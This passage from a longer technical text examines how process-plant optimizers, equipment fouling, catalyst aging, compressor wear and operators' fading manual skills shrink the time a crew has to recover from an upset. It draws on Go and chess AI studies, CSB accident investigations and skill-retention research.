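The strongest evidence that people can learn unfamiliar strategies from software comes from board games. In Go, two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol, using many unorthodox tactics. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020. For each move, they used a superhuman Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the program's choice. On average, the chance was about 3.5 percentage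 points lower after the human move.

For 19 months after the match, professionals could study AlphaGo's moves but not how it chose them, and their own play hardly improved. In October 2017 the open-source program Leela Zero came out, followed by similar programs and teaching tools. Players could now set up any position, see how the program rated each move, and follow its replies to the alternatives. Their moves then improved markedly. Professionals in military service, who could not learn from the programs, did not improve.

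The timing suggests that access to the program's reasoning mattered more than seeing its moves. It isn't conclusive, because players had also had longer to absorb AlphaGo's ideas, and those in military service probably had less time for Go in general. Shin (2023) found that players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and that these moves became associated with better decisions, so professionals may have started to experiment as well as copy.

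The improvement appeared only in the first 50 moves of a game. Shin and colleagues suspect that the middle of a game is too complex, and varies too much between games, for players to draw general lessons from it. Steady operation recurs on a plant much as openings do in the game, while an upset, like the middle of a game, can develop in many ways. If the comparison holds, crews will learn an optimizer's usual operating points more easily than how to recover from an upset.

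Top chess players have also learned from a machine, in a more controlled setting. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They searched the internal workings of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, for ideas that guided its play, and kept only those that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games. The first requirement alone removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

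Each grandmaster tried puzzles based on three or four of these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 25 percent correct to 47 percent. Results improved on 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. With so few participants and no comparison group, they could not rule out that the puzzles varied in difficulty or that the grandmasters had just learned to look for stranger moves.

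These players had advantages that a control-room crew may lack. They were already experts, they studied deliberately, and a board position doesn't change while a player thinks. The grandmasters committed to an answer before they saw AlphaZero's, and Go players could compare any move with the alternatives. An operator watching an optimizer sees only the move it made, whose effects are mixed with those of weather and feed changes, and never finds out what another move would have done.

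The grandmasters also studied carefully chosen examples. When Schut and colleagues trained a weaker version of AlphaZero, it learned much more from examples selected to illustrate one idea than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. What crews see in an ordinary week of optimizer operation is closer to the random positions.

### When exposure widens the region

The easiest way to help a crew learn from an optimizer is to explain its moves. A useful explanation would show the response that the optimizer's model predicts and how the alternatives compare, as the Go tools did. Operators should also make their own prediction first. For example, before the optimizer raises the example reactor from 288 °C to 290 °C, the screen could ask how far the cooling valve will open, then show the result. Checking the optimizer would then become the kind of watching that helped Osman's students. A plant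 is far more complicated than their water tank, so the owner would have to test whether the crew's predictions improve.

Crews also need hands-on practice at the new operating point. Shepherd (1992), writing about training in the process industries, sees benefits in learning on a running plant, where trainees observe the actual signals, get a feel for the controls and experience the pace of the work. He also warns that the hazards of such plants make this kind of training a particular concern. The owner can't rely on a crew to recover from a hotter setpoint until the crew has practiced there, but practicing there puts the plant at risk before the crew is ready.

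One solution is to move in small steps. The weakest shift could practice at 291 °C, the hottest point from which it can already recover the reactor. If practice cut the time it needs from 15 to 13 minutes, the limit would rise to 292.2 °C, and the shift could practice there next. Crews could avoid the exposure altogether by using a simulator, but they may learn the wrong response if its model of the new point is based on little real data.

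To rehearse a recovery, the crew has to start from the new point, face the specified upset, and bring the plant back in the time available without the optimizer. Running the plant by hand at the new point does not give them this practice. A simulator is the obvious place to do it. Testing immediately after training could overstate what the crew will remember months later. Kluge, Ritzmann and colleagues, in *The interaction of drill and practice and error training with individual differences*, trained 38 people on a simulated process for 5 hours and tested them nine weeks later. Hockey, Sauer and Wastell, in *Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control*, tested people on both familiar and unfamiliar faults after 6 hours of training. An owner could give a crew a delayed test with unfamiliar faults to find out whether it had learned more than a fixed sequence of moves.

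Every shift has to benefit, because the slowest one sets the time needed. Choi (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that less skilled Go professionals gained more from an AI program, which would be encouraging if it carried over to plants. But younger players also gained more than older ones, so shifts with older and younger operators may learn at different rates.

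## How fouling, catalyst aging and wear shrink the region

A crew that gets faster with practice can still lose time overall because the equipment deteriorates. The losses from fouling, catalyst aging and wear combine. An optimizer that compensates well for them can keep every reading on target while the recoverable region shrinks.

### Fouling

In the example reactor's upset, the reaction releases 10 MW and the clean cooling system removes 9.4 MW. If deposits cut the cooling capacity by 5 percent, to 8.93 MW, the surplus grows from 0.6 to 1.07 MW and the temperature climbs 1.07 °C a minute. The weakest shift still needs 15 minutes, so

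highest recoverable temperature = 300 − 15 × 1.07 = 284 °C.

That is 7 °C lower than with clean equipment. A crew that started from the old limit of 291 °C would have a little over 8 minutes.

The lost 0.47 MW is small compared with the 9.4 MW of cooling, but it nearly doubles the surplus that heats the reactor. If the upset had left 5 MW of cooling and a surplus of 5 MW, losing 5 percent of the cooling would have made the temperature rise only 5 percent faster. The crew would have had very little time with or without the fouling. Fouling therefore matters most, in relative terms, for the slow upsets that operators have a chance of handling.

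Fouling can even cause an upset that a clean system would prevent. If the clean system could remove 10.2 MW, the reactor would not heat up in this event, and the crew would have no time limit for responding. If fouling cut that capacity by 5 percent, to 9.69 MW, the temperature would rise 0.31 °C a minute.

For a crew that needs N minutes and a cooling system that has lost a fraction f of its capacity, the limit in the original example is

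highest recoverable temperature = 300 − N × (0.6 + 9.4 f).

Because N and f are multiplied, slower crews lose more. With a 5 percent loss, a crew that takes 15 minutes loses 7 °C, compared with 4.7 °C for a crew that takes 10 minutes.

The deposit itself can be very thin. It adds a thermal resistance to the wall between the hot and cold sides:

1/U = 1/U(clean) + deposit thickness / deposit conductivity,

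where U is the heat that crosses each square meter per degree of temperature difference. With a clean value of 500 watts per square meter per degree and a deposit that conducts 1 watt per meter per degree, a layer about 0.1 millimeters thick reduces U by 5 percent. The cooling capacity falls by the same proportion if heat transfer is what limits it and the coolant flow stays the same. Deposits that also obstruct the flow do more damage.

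How fast this happens depends on the fluids. The chillers in Luo and colleagues' tests lost capacity over months or years. Suppose the reactor's cooling system lost 5 percent of its capacity evenly over a year, and the owner had capped the permitted range at 290 °C, 1 °C below the original limit. The loss would use up that margin in less than two months.

A 2007 explosion at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, shows how little time a cooling failure can leave operators to respond. T2 made a gasoline additive in a batch reactor cooled with city water. At 1:23 p.m. the operator had a colleague call the owners about a cooling problem, and by 1:33 the reactor had burst, killing four people. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) considered insufficient cooling the only credible cause. CSB (2009) listed mineral scale among several faults that could have weakened the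 cooling, but according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB blames cooling system flaw for T2 blast*, the agency thought a blocked water pipe or a failed valve was likely. The accident is therefore weak evidence about fouling but stronger evidence about neglected cooling equipment, since T2 ran parts until they failed and had no backup water the operator could use at once.

### The standby reboiler at Williams Geismar

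Fouling can also lead people to use equipment whose condition they don't know, as happened in June 2013 at a Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana, that makes ethylene and propylene. CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) describes two reboilers, which are heat exchangers that boil liquid for a distillation column. Hot process water flowed through their tubes and left an oily, tarry deposit. Both reboilers originally ran together, so Williams had to stop the column to clean them. In 2001 it installed valves so that one reboiler could run while the other was kept clean in reserve, typically for a couple of years.

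When closed, the new valves also cut the standby reboiler off from its pressure relief valve, which was on top of the column. Williams reviewed the safety of the change only after the plant was running with the new valves, and the review missed this hazard. Liquid propane collected in one reboiler during its 16 months on standby. It may have come through a valve that leaked or that someone had opened by mistake. The reboiler had no pressure gauge, so nobody knew the propane was there.

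On the morning of the accident, the plant manager noted that water flow through the working reboiler had dropped gradually over the past day. An operations supervisor suspected fouling and tried to discuss switching to the standby reboiler with the operations manager, who was unavailable. At 8:33 the supervisor probably opened the hot-water valves on the standby reboiler. The propane inside expanded as it warmed until it had no room left, and it burst the steel shell about three minutes later. The explosion and fire killed two employees, and 167 people reported injuries.

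The CSB attributes the accident to weak safety management, which had left the reboiler without overpressure protection. Fouling also contributed. Williams had installed the valves so that it could clean fouled reboilers without stopping the column, and the supervisor turned to the standby reboiler because the working one seemed fouled. The crew had about three minutes to respond and no instrument on the shell to alert them. A calculation of the recoverable region that relies on standby equipment can be badly wrong if nobody has checked that equipment for 16 months.

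### Catalyst aging

The Arrhenius law gives the temperature increase that makes up for a catalyst's lost activity. It makes the rate proportional to exp(−E/RT), where E is the activation energy, R is here the gas constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. If the fresh catalyst ran at T0, the rate stays the same when

activity × exp(−E/RT) = exp(−E/RT0).

Taking logarithms gives

ln(activity) = (E/R)(1/T − 1/T0).

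Suppose the example reactor starts at 280 °C, or 553 K, with E/R equal to 15,000 K. After a 30 percent loss, the activity is 0.7 and the equation gives a temperature of 287.4 °C, about 7 °C higher than at the start. The increase is larger if the activation energy is lower. With the 100 kilojoules per mole used earlier, E/R is about 12,000 K and the increase is about 9 °C.

Fouling and aging together do what neither does alone:

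| Time available | Clean cooling | 5 percent of cooling lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh catalyst, 280 °C | 33 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Aged catalyst, 287.4 °C | 21 minutes | 12 minutes |

The 15-minute crew can recover the reactor in every case except the last. An engineer who checked the two effects separately would find enough time in both cases. If both losses built up evenly over a year, the operating temperature would pass the limit after just over nine months. These times are based on constant heat release during the upset, as in the original example, so the real ones would be shorter.

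Refiners see the same drift in hydrotreaters, which use hydrogen and a catalyst to remove sulfur and other impurities from oil. They raise the average temperature of the catalyst bed from the start of the run, when the catalyst is fresh, to the end, when it can no longer meet the product specification at normal throughput. Layton (2025), in *Maximise utilisation of high-activity hydrotreating catalysts*, reports that the required increase has exceeded 1 °C a month in some commercial units. At 1 °C a month, a unit that started at 340 °C would be at 364 °C after two years, and the example reactor would use up its 7 °C in about seven months.

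Run length varies a great deal even within one refinery. Oil & Gas Journal's *Hydrotreating Optimization-1* lists five completed runs between 1986 and 1990 at a unit that treated heavy gas oil, which lasted from 178 to 377 days. One run ended after 205 days with rapid deactivation.

The decline is also uneven within a run. An article on diesel hydrotreating in the refining magazine PTQ (2025) describes an S-shaped curve in the required reactor temperature. The temperature rises steeply at first because coke, a carbon deposit, forms quickly on the fresh catalyst. The rise then steadies and becomes steep again at the end of the cycle. An owner who extrapolates from the middle of the run will therefore overestimate the margin at the end, when the reactor is also at its hottest. A model trained on plant data will also overestimate it if the data don't include the end of a run.

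When operators raise the bed temperature to compensate for lost catalyst activity, the catalyst deactivates faster and they need the next increase sooner (Oil & Gas Journal, *Refiners suffer penalties when overtreating diesel*). Contamination can also cause a sudden loss of activity. PTQ (2025) mentions several cases in which arsenic unexpectedly deactivated the catalyst in units treating naphtha, a light petroleum fraction that staff rarely test for metals. These units normally lose almost no activity to coking, so operators would have had little warning from past operation.

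Using a catalyst efficiently can also remove a reserve of activity. At the refinery with the five runs, metals and coke exhausted the catalyst in the first of two reactors while the second still had plenty of activity. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Hydrotreating Optimization-Conclusion*, the refinery planned to work the second reactor harder so that both would wear out together. This was expected to give the longest run, but it would leave little activity in either reactor at the end. An optimizer that minimizes catalyst cost would tend to produce the same plan.

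### Wear in compressors

A compressor has a lower and an upper limit on flow. If the flow is too low for the pressure the compressor must deliver, the compressor surges. Gas repeatedly stops and rushes backward through the machine, which can severely damage it. At the upper limit, the compressor can't move any more gas at its available speed and power.

Wear can bring both limits closer to the normal operating point. Erosion and deposits roughen the blades and passages, so the flow may break down earlier and surge may begin at a higher flow rate than when the machine was new. Worn internal seals let compressed gas leak back toward the inlet, so less is delivered. The compressor then has to run faster to do the same job, which leaves less speed in reserve.

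Suppose a new compressor surges at 60 percent of its design flow, and wear raises that threshold to 64 percent. While the plant is running at 78 percent, a filter upstream begins to plug, and the flow falls by one percentage point a minute. The crew has 18 minutes before surge with the new compressor and 14 with the worn one. A crew that needs 15 minutes can recover the plant only with the new compressor.

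Surge develops in seconds, so plants rely on an automatic valve as the last defense. The valve sends gas back to the inlet, and its timing depends on an estimate of where surge begins. If engineers set that estimate for the new machine and never update it, the valve may open too late once the machine is worn. Recycling gas also wastes energy, so an optimizer may keep it to a minimum. A later section covers algorithms that track a compressor's changing limits.

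The upper limit matters when a recovery needs more flow than usual. If the worn machine is already at full speed, the crew cannot increase the flow, even though the same move worked in a drill a few years earlier.

### How compensation hides the loss

As mentioned earlier, opening the cooling valve further can hide a loss of cooling. Suppose the example reactor releases 8 MW in normal operation at 280 °C, and the heat removed is proportional to the valve opening:

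| Cooling capacity lost | Reactor temperature | Valve opening | Highest recoverable temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 280 °C | 85 percent | 291 °C |
| 5 percent | 280 °C | 90 percent | 284 °C |
| 10 percent | 280 °C | 95 percent | 277 °C |
| 15 percent | 280 °C | 100 percent | 270 °C |

The reactor leaves the recoverable region when the cooling loss reaches about 8 percent. At that point the valve is 92 percent open and can still control the temperature. The valve is fully open when the loss reaches nearly 15 percent, and any further fouling then heats the reactor. A crew that waited for the temperature to rise would have been running the reactor outside the region for almost half of the fouling process.

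Researchers in resilience engineering, the study of how systems cope with disturbances, call this pattern decompensation. Compensation works until its capacity is exhausted, and then performance drops suddenly. An optimizer can delay that drop longer than a single controller can. It may lower the feed rate slightly, shift load to another cooler or change the coolant temperature. This spreads the loss over several variables, and each variable moves too little to attract attention.

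The valve position still contains the information that the temperature lacks. Layton, in PTQ (2025), recommends tracking valve positions and exchanger fouling as well as catalyst deactivation. He also warns that correlations learned only from data have sometimes been completely wrong. In some units, they linked a loss of catalyst activity to cracked stock, a feed that ages catalysts quickly, when the real cause was fouling at the top of the bed, which spread the flow unevenly. Skimming off the top of the bed restored most of the activity. An optimizer relying on such a correlation might avoid a harmless feed while the fouling continued.

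Wear can stay hidden for years if the worn part has one function in normal operation and another in an emergency. In 2018, Husky Energy's refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, had a fluid catalytic cracking unit, which circulates hot powdered catalyst between a reactor full of hydrocarbons and a regenerator supplied with air. A slide valve regulated the flow of used catalyst out of the reactor. Staff also believed that closing this valve during a shutdown would hold back enough catalyst to keep air out of the reactor.

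The moving catalyst wears away the valve. According to CSB's *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022), an inspection in 2013 found that erosion had removed about 85 percent of the metal and hard facing from one part of the valve's seat. Yet an employee told investigators that staff had noticed no adverse effect on control during normal operation. When the valve is already partly open, the controller can compensate for a slightly larger gap by closing the valve further.

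In April 2018, after another five years of operation, the refinery shut the unit down for maintenance. The eroded valve could not hold the catalyst, and air passed through to the hydrocarbon side. The mixture exploded, and 36 workers sought medical attention. The operator at the controls had seen nonzero pressure readings across the valve and had taken them to mean that catalyst was still in place.

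Erosion was only one cause. Slide valves let gas through even when new, so refineries normally keep air out by controlling the pressures across the whole unit and using steam in the reactor as a barrier. But the CSB concluded that, because of the erosion, the valve couldn't maintain the catalyst level and let through more air than an undamaged one would have. It also thought the refinery had accepted the wear because staff didn't believe it impaired normal operation.

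CSB's *Factual Investigative Update* (2018) compares this accident with a 2015 explosion at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, where a similar valve had lost about 16 square inches (100 square centimeters) of material in six years and could no longer seal. Both units were near the end of an operating cycle. Refineries typically inspect these valves only every four to six years, when the unit is down, so near the end of a cycle the valves are most worn and have gone longest without inspection. The two accidents show that good control in normal operation is poor evidence that a shutdown will work, though they can't show how often hidden wear is harmless.

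Engineers can build degradation into an optimizer's model. In PTQ (2026), the AI supplier Imubit argues that conventional advanced process control makes no allowance for accumulated damage. Imubit trained software on several years of data from a refinery furnace, including episodes of rapid fouling. The software predicted how many days remained before the furnace tubes became too hot and advised operators how to spread the heat among the tubes. Imubit reports about 33 percent less furnace-related downtime and higher conversion of feed into products.

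These are a vendor's figures from one site, and the refinery used part of the benefit to run harder. The model kept fouling at levels the equipment could recover from, but it did not calculate how long a crew would have to respond after an upset. Better forecasts of degradation could lead an owner to use up margin the crew needs, unless the optimizer also has a limit based on that response time.

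### When margin comes back

Maintenance can restore in a day what the plant lost over a year. Cleaning the example reactor's cooling system raises the highest recoverable temperature from 284 back to 291 °C. Replacing the catalyst lets the reactor return from 287.4 to 280 °C. Together, these two steps increase the time available from 12 to 33 minutes.

The gain depends on changing the setpoint along with the catalyst, because fresh catalyst at the old setpoint is far more dangerous than old catalyst. If the optimizer left the reactor at 287.4 °C with fresh catalyst, the reaction would run 43 percent faster (1/0.7 times as fast), given enough feed. The same upset would then release 14.3 MW of heat instead of 10 MW. Even clean cooling would leave a surplus of 4.9 MW, and the reactor would reach its trip temperature in less than 3 minutes.

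Many refinery units are especially vulnerable in the first month after a catalyst change, according to *Question 20A*, a 2019 answer to refiners by Miller, a specialist at the supplier Shell Catalysts & Technologies. The top beds, which had lost activity in the previous cycle, may suddenly release much more heat. Operators then have to redistribute, sometimes drastically, the cold hydrogen injected between beds to cool the reactor. Miller advises moving slowly toward the ideal conditions and keeping the feeds most likely to form coke out of the reactor for the first three days.

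Miller says the acceptable temperature rise across a bed can differ between the start and end of a run. A rise that is safe at the low starting temperature may be unsafe at the end, when heat alone breaks down more of the oil. His limits also depend on how well operators can control the unit in an emergency, including how much cooling hydrogen they have. Some refiners thus already consider how much time a crew has when they set limits, although Miller gives no figures in minutes.

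Catalyst activity may also return without maintenance. This possibility is central to a disagreement about a 1997 accident at Tosco's Avon refinery in Martinez, California. The accident involved a hydrocracker, which uses hydrogen and a catalyst to break heavy oil into lighter fuels, a process that gives off heat. After a leak upstream, feed with too much nitrogen reached the hydrocracker and partly deactivated its catalyst. Operators kept the reactors at 322 to 338 °C, above the usual 315 °C, to help drive off the nitrogen (Abhari and Tomlinson, *Seven minutes to failure*, 2023).

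That evening, the temperature at the outlet of one catalyst bed rose from 331 to 439 °C in 40 seconds. The operators doubted their readings, which jumped between high, low and zero. Their written procedure required them to release the reactor's pressure, which would have slowed the reaction, but they didn't. Seven minutes after the rise began, an outlet pipe ruptured. The explosion injured 46 people and killed an operator who had gone to read a temperature panel beside the reactor.

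Abhari and Tomlinson stress that a catalyst can recover quickly from nitrogen poisoning once the feed becomes cleaner. A reactor that operators have heated to compensate for a weak catalyst would then be too hot for the recovered one. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1998) considered and rejected this explanation, noting that the inlet temperature had risen slowly and that the catalyst manufacturer could not reproduce a sudden temperature rise in tests with deactivated catalyst. It thought the most likely origin was a hot spot caused by uneven flow.

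The EPA's explanation of this accident is better supported because it rests on tests and an inspection of the reactors. Inspectors also found pillars of catalyst fused with coke in the same bed of all three reactors. Such pillars usually take a long time to form, which suggests that poor flow and excessive temperatures had been a problem for some time. The EPA considered the pillar in the failed reactor too narrow to have disturbed the flow much by itself. Rapid recovery of a catalyst remains a plausible hazard elsewhere, and based on the reactor arithmetic, it could leave operators little time to respond.

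Once the runaway had started, extra cooling would not have stopped it. The EPA estimated that the last bed needed at least three times the system's maximum flow of cold hydrogen. Abhari and Tomlinson consider seven minutes too short for operators to act reliably and argue that the pressure release should be automatic. If the crew still needs 15 minutes to act, a new catalyst or a clean exchanger doesn't give them a useful margin in an upset this fast.

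Restoring equipment also carries risks. PTQ (2026) describes shutdown and startup as times of increased danger, when staff run equipment in unusual ways. Temporary routes for emptying and cleaning vessels can carry debris into parts of a unit that normally stay clean, so cleaning one exchanger may foul another without the owner knowing.

After the restart, the plant also responds differently than it did before the shutdown. With clean cooling, the example reactor's valve is 85 percent open instead of 90, and each further movement removes more heat. With fresh catalyst, a small increase in temperature speeds up the reaction more than it did a month earlier at the same setpoint. The region is wider than before the shutdown, but some of what the crew learned at the end of the last run no longer applies.

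## How fading skills and staff turnover shrink the region

Clean equipment and fresh catalyst give a crew more time to recover the plant, but the crew may have become slower. Operators who rarely run a plant by hand lose some of their ability to do it, and experienced operators leave. Both changes can go unnoticed while a good optimizer runs the plant, because nobody needs those abilities until operators have to take over.

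### A slower crew on fouled equipment

Suppose the weakest shift at the example reactor once needed 15 minutes to stop the temperature rise and now needs 25. With clean cooling, the temperature climbs 0.6 °C a minute, so

highest recoverable temperature = 300 − 25 × 0.6 = 285 °C.

With 5 percent of the cooling lost to fouling, it climbs 1.07 °C a minute, and the limit is much lower:

| Highest recoverable temperature | Crew needs 15 minutes | Crew needs 25 minutes |
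|---|---|---|
| Clean cooling | 291 °C | 285 °C |
| 5 percent of cooling lost | 284 °C | 273 °C |

Fouling alone lowers the limit by 7 °C, and the slower crew alone lowers it by 6 °C. Together they lower it by nearly 18 °C, which is 4.7 °C more than the sum, because the fouled reactor heats up 0.47 °C more than a clean one in each of the crew's 10 extra minutes. An engineer who measured the two losses separately and added them would set the limit at 278 °C. From there the fouled reactor would trip in less than 21 minutes, about 4 minutes before the crew finished.

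The slower crew also has less warning. With fresh catalyst, the reactor runs at 280 °C. The 15-minute crew can recover it from there until fouling has cut cooling capacity by about 8 percent, but the 25-minute crew can do so only until the loss reaches about 2 percent. If the system loses 5 percent a year, the slower crew reaches its limit after five months, compared with nineteen for the faster crew. At five months, the cooling valve would be 87 percent open, compared with 85 percent when the system is clean, and few operators would notice the difference.

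By the same arithmetic, training that brings the crew's time back from 25 minutes to 15 raises the limit by almost 11 °C when the cooling is fouled, compared with 6 °C when it is clean.

### Students who watched a column run itself

The increase from 15 to 25 minutes is an assumption. The experiment closest to a control room with an optimizer measured accuracy rather than time. *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023), a Chemical Processing interview with human factors engineer Dave Strobhar, describes the experiment. Strobhar founded the Center for Operator Performance, which Emerson calls a consortium of operating companies and vendors.

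People in the industry had suspected for over a decade that operators lose skill when APC does most of the operating. Some companies switched it off for a week at a time, without data on whether they needed to. The center commissioned James Henry of Lamar University to find out. Engineering students spent about three weeks learning to run a simulated debutanizer, a distillation column that separates butane and lighter substances from heavier ones. Henry then split them into groups that spent different lengths of time with APC on and off.

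After one week with APC on, the students had lost about 10 percent of their skill. After two weeks without touching the process, their accuracy had fallen from about 60 percent to about 30 percent. It then stayed level, even for students who went up to six weeks without touching the process.

Strobhar expects trained operators to score better than students but to show the same pattern, as they have in other comparisons. That is a reasonable guess about the direction of the effect but less so about its timing, because three weeks of training leaves a skill fragile, while an operator may have run a column by hand for years before the plant installed APC. The student results show that a recently learned control skill can fade within two weeks of watching, but not how many minutes an experienced crew would lose. Strobhar also gives no group sizes or margins of error.

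If operators do lose skill this fast, switching off APC for one week every few months would leave their skill near its lowest level most of the time. Strobhar suggests that an hour in each shift might work better, though he has no data on it. Either way, the training is very expensive because the plant gives up the money that APC would have earned. At some batch plants, people have accepted that nobody can run the process by hand anymore, and the plant stops when the automation fails. Strobhar doubts that a large continuous plant could do the same.

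### How long a skill lasts without use

A much larger body of evidence suggests that skill keeps fading after two weeks, so a limit based on a single measurement of the crew at that point may not last. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis, combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on people who had learned a practical skill and then stopped using it. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months.

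The Lamar result is compatible with this. In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, the dissertation behind the meta-analysis, Tatel (2023) fitted straight lines to the data, which show a loss already present soon after training. The Lamar students may have kept losing skill slowly after the second week. At 0.08 standard deviations a month, the added loss over another four weeks would be too small for most student experiments to detect.

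Tatel's lines predict these losses, in standard deviations:

| Time without regular use | Accuracy | Speed | Measures that mix both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 12 months | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| 24 months | 2.12 | 1.66 | 2.07 |

A loss of one standard deviation takes an average performer down to the level of the 16th percentile at the end of training.

Suppose the times that freshly trained shifts need have a standard deviation of 2 minutes. A year without practice would then add 1.8 minutes, so the example shift would need 16.8 minutes and its limit with clean cooling would fall from 291 to 289.9 °C. The standard deviation would have to be about 11 minutes for a year's loss of speed alone to add 10 minutes. A crew is more likely to lose 10 minutes by misreading the upset or missing a step and having to start again.

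The two-year figures rest on little evidence, because only 14 of the intervals that Tatel collected were longer than a year and nearly half were shorter than a week. Results also varied widely between studies. People lost accuracy more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, and more slowly if they had an occasional chance to perform the task. Both findings suggest that working operators lose less accuracy than the average in the table.

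However, Tatel included only skills that involve physical movement, and much of a recovery is working out what is wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If operators are similar, the time a crew needs to diagnose an upset could grow more than the time it needs to carry out the corrective actions.

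### What a half-hour refresher preserves

Practice can slow the loss of skill. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, compared several kinds of refresher in three experiments with 80 engineering students each. The students spent two hours learning to start up a simulated plant that separates waste water into clean water and gas. A week later, three of the four groups in each experiment had a refresher of about half an hour. In the third week, everyone started up the plant again without help.

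One refresher group practiced the start-up four times with the manual. Another had a single attempt, as a test, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on it. A third rehearsed the steps on a computer without running the plant, for example by putting them in order. The three experiments used different procedures: a fixed sequence of steps, a sequence whose last steps depended on a temperature, and two sequences in parallel. The groups' average output of purified gas in the final test was:

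| Refresher | Fixed sequence | Sequence with a condition | Parallel sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 207 liters | 106 liters | 294 liters |
| Test | 135 liters | 160 liters | 159 liters |
| Rehearsal without the plant | 113 liters | 1 liter | 157 liters |
| None | 83 liters | 19 liters | 44 liters |

At the end of training, the groups with no refresher produced 337, 396 and 490 liters. Two weeks later they produced a quarter of that or less. Across all three experiments, students with a refresher made fewer mistakes than those without, and practice prevented more mistakes than a test did. The practice group had four runs and the test group had one, so the comparison doesn't show which is better for the same number of runs. In the sequence with a condition, the refresher groups' combined advantage in output was not statistically reliable.

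Output exaggerates the loss of skill because the students had only three or four minutes, and a late or missing step could leave them with no gas at all. Start-up times are more relevant to a recovery. In the fixed sequence, the average start-up time rose from 96 to 152 seconds without a refresher and from 100 to 123 seconds with practice. If the example shift slowed in the same proportions, its 15 minutes would become 23.7 minutes without a refresher, and its limit would be 285.8 °C with clean cooling and about 275 °C with fouled cooling. With practice, the time would be 18.5 minutes, and the limits would be 288.9 °C and about 280 °C.

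The assumed 25 minutes is probably pessimistic, though not absurd. The students already knew which procedure to carry out. If only the 6 minutes that the shift spends carrying out its moves grew in this way, the shift would need about 18.5 minutes in total, even without a refresher. The students were also novices, and Frank and Kluge assume that job experience reduces the loss at least a little. They also warn against applying results from a gap of weeks to gaps of months or years.

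In *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019) used the same simulation to test whether stress makes the loss of skill worse. About half of the 76 engineering students practiced the start-up a week after training. Two weeks after training, about half of each group did a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of an unfriendly panel. All the students then started up the simulated plant.

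On the first attempt, students who had practiced produced about 276 liters if stressed and 257 if not, while the others produced about 150 and 127. The refresher therefore increased output substantially, while stress had no reliable effect on it. But stress interfered with a side task, reading a tank level three times during the start-up. Students who had practiced made all three readings when calm and 2.4 on average when stressed. A stressed crew might likewise carry out the recovery procedure correctly but miss a warning elsewhere on the plant. The panel is less stressful than a real emergency, though, and the students faced it before the start-up, not during it.

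By the third attempt, the groups' output no longer differed significantly. This fits the theory that Frank and Kluge draw on, in which a skill stays in memory and people lose only their access to it. A few practice runs may bring it back, but a crew can't practice once an upset has begun. An owner who times drills should therefore use each shift's first attempt rather than the average of five, which would include the effect of relearning.

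These students all worked on simulations of one small plant. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (Klostermann, Conein and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 58 studies on a wider range of complex tasks and also found that even minor refreshers reduce skill loss.

### Does automation itself make people worse?

Jamieson and Skraaning, who studied licensed nuclear operators, question whether more automation reliably worsens human performance. Their participants were much closer to a real control-room crew than the students at Lamar or in Kluge's laboratory. Licensed operators also have to keep practicing to stay licensed, which may protect them from the losses that the students showed. These results are a good reason not to assume that a crew must get worse because software runs the plant. But they concern how people perform with more or less automation, not what they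 remember after months without practice, so they don't show that a crew can stop practicing and keep its skill.

Evidence from medicine is also in dispute. In a study of colonoscopy, doctors began using AI to help detect adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of procedures without the AI in which they found at least one adenoma then fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Margondai and colleagues object to reading this as a loss of skill because the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and two other measures of detection did not fall significantly. They also cite evidence from an older technology, the calculator, which improved students' mathematical skills according to reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies.

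Calculators are a weak comparison for plant automation because students keep solving problems while using them, whereas an operator may go weeks without controlling a plant that an optimizer runs. Recent practice seems to matter more than the presence of automation. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 airline pilots who flew a precision approach by hand, in which recent flight practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did.

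Years of service are therefore a poor measure of an operator's readiness, so plant owners have to test for it. An operator with 25 years on the unit, the last three spent watching an optimizer, may be slower than a colleague with five years who practices every month.

### When people leave

Unlike operators whose skills have faded, those who join after the optimizer takes over may never have learned to bring the plant back from an upset by hand, since they can work for years without doing it. A refresher can't restore a skill they never had. Frank and Kluge excluded 14 of their 240 students from the analysis because those students had not reached the required output in training. Unless someone tests the operators, a plant's managers may not know that they have such people on shift.

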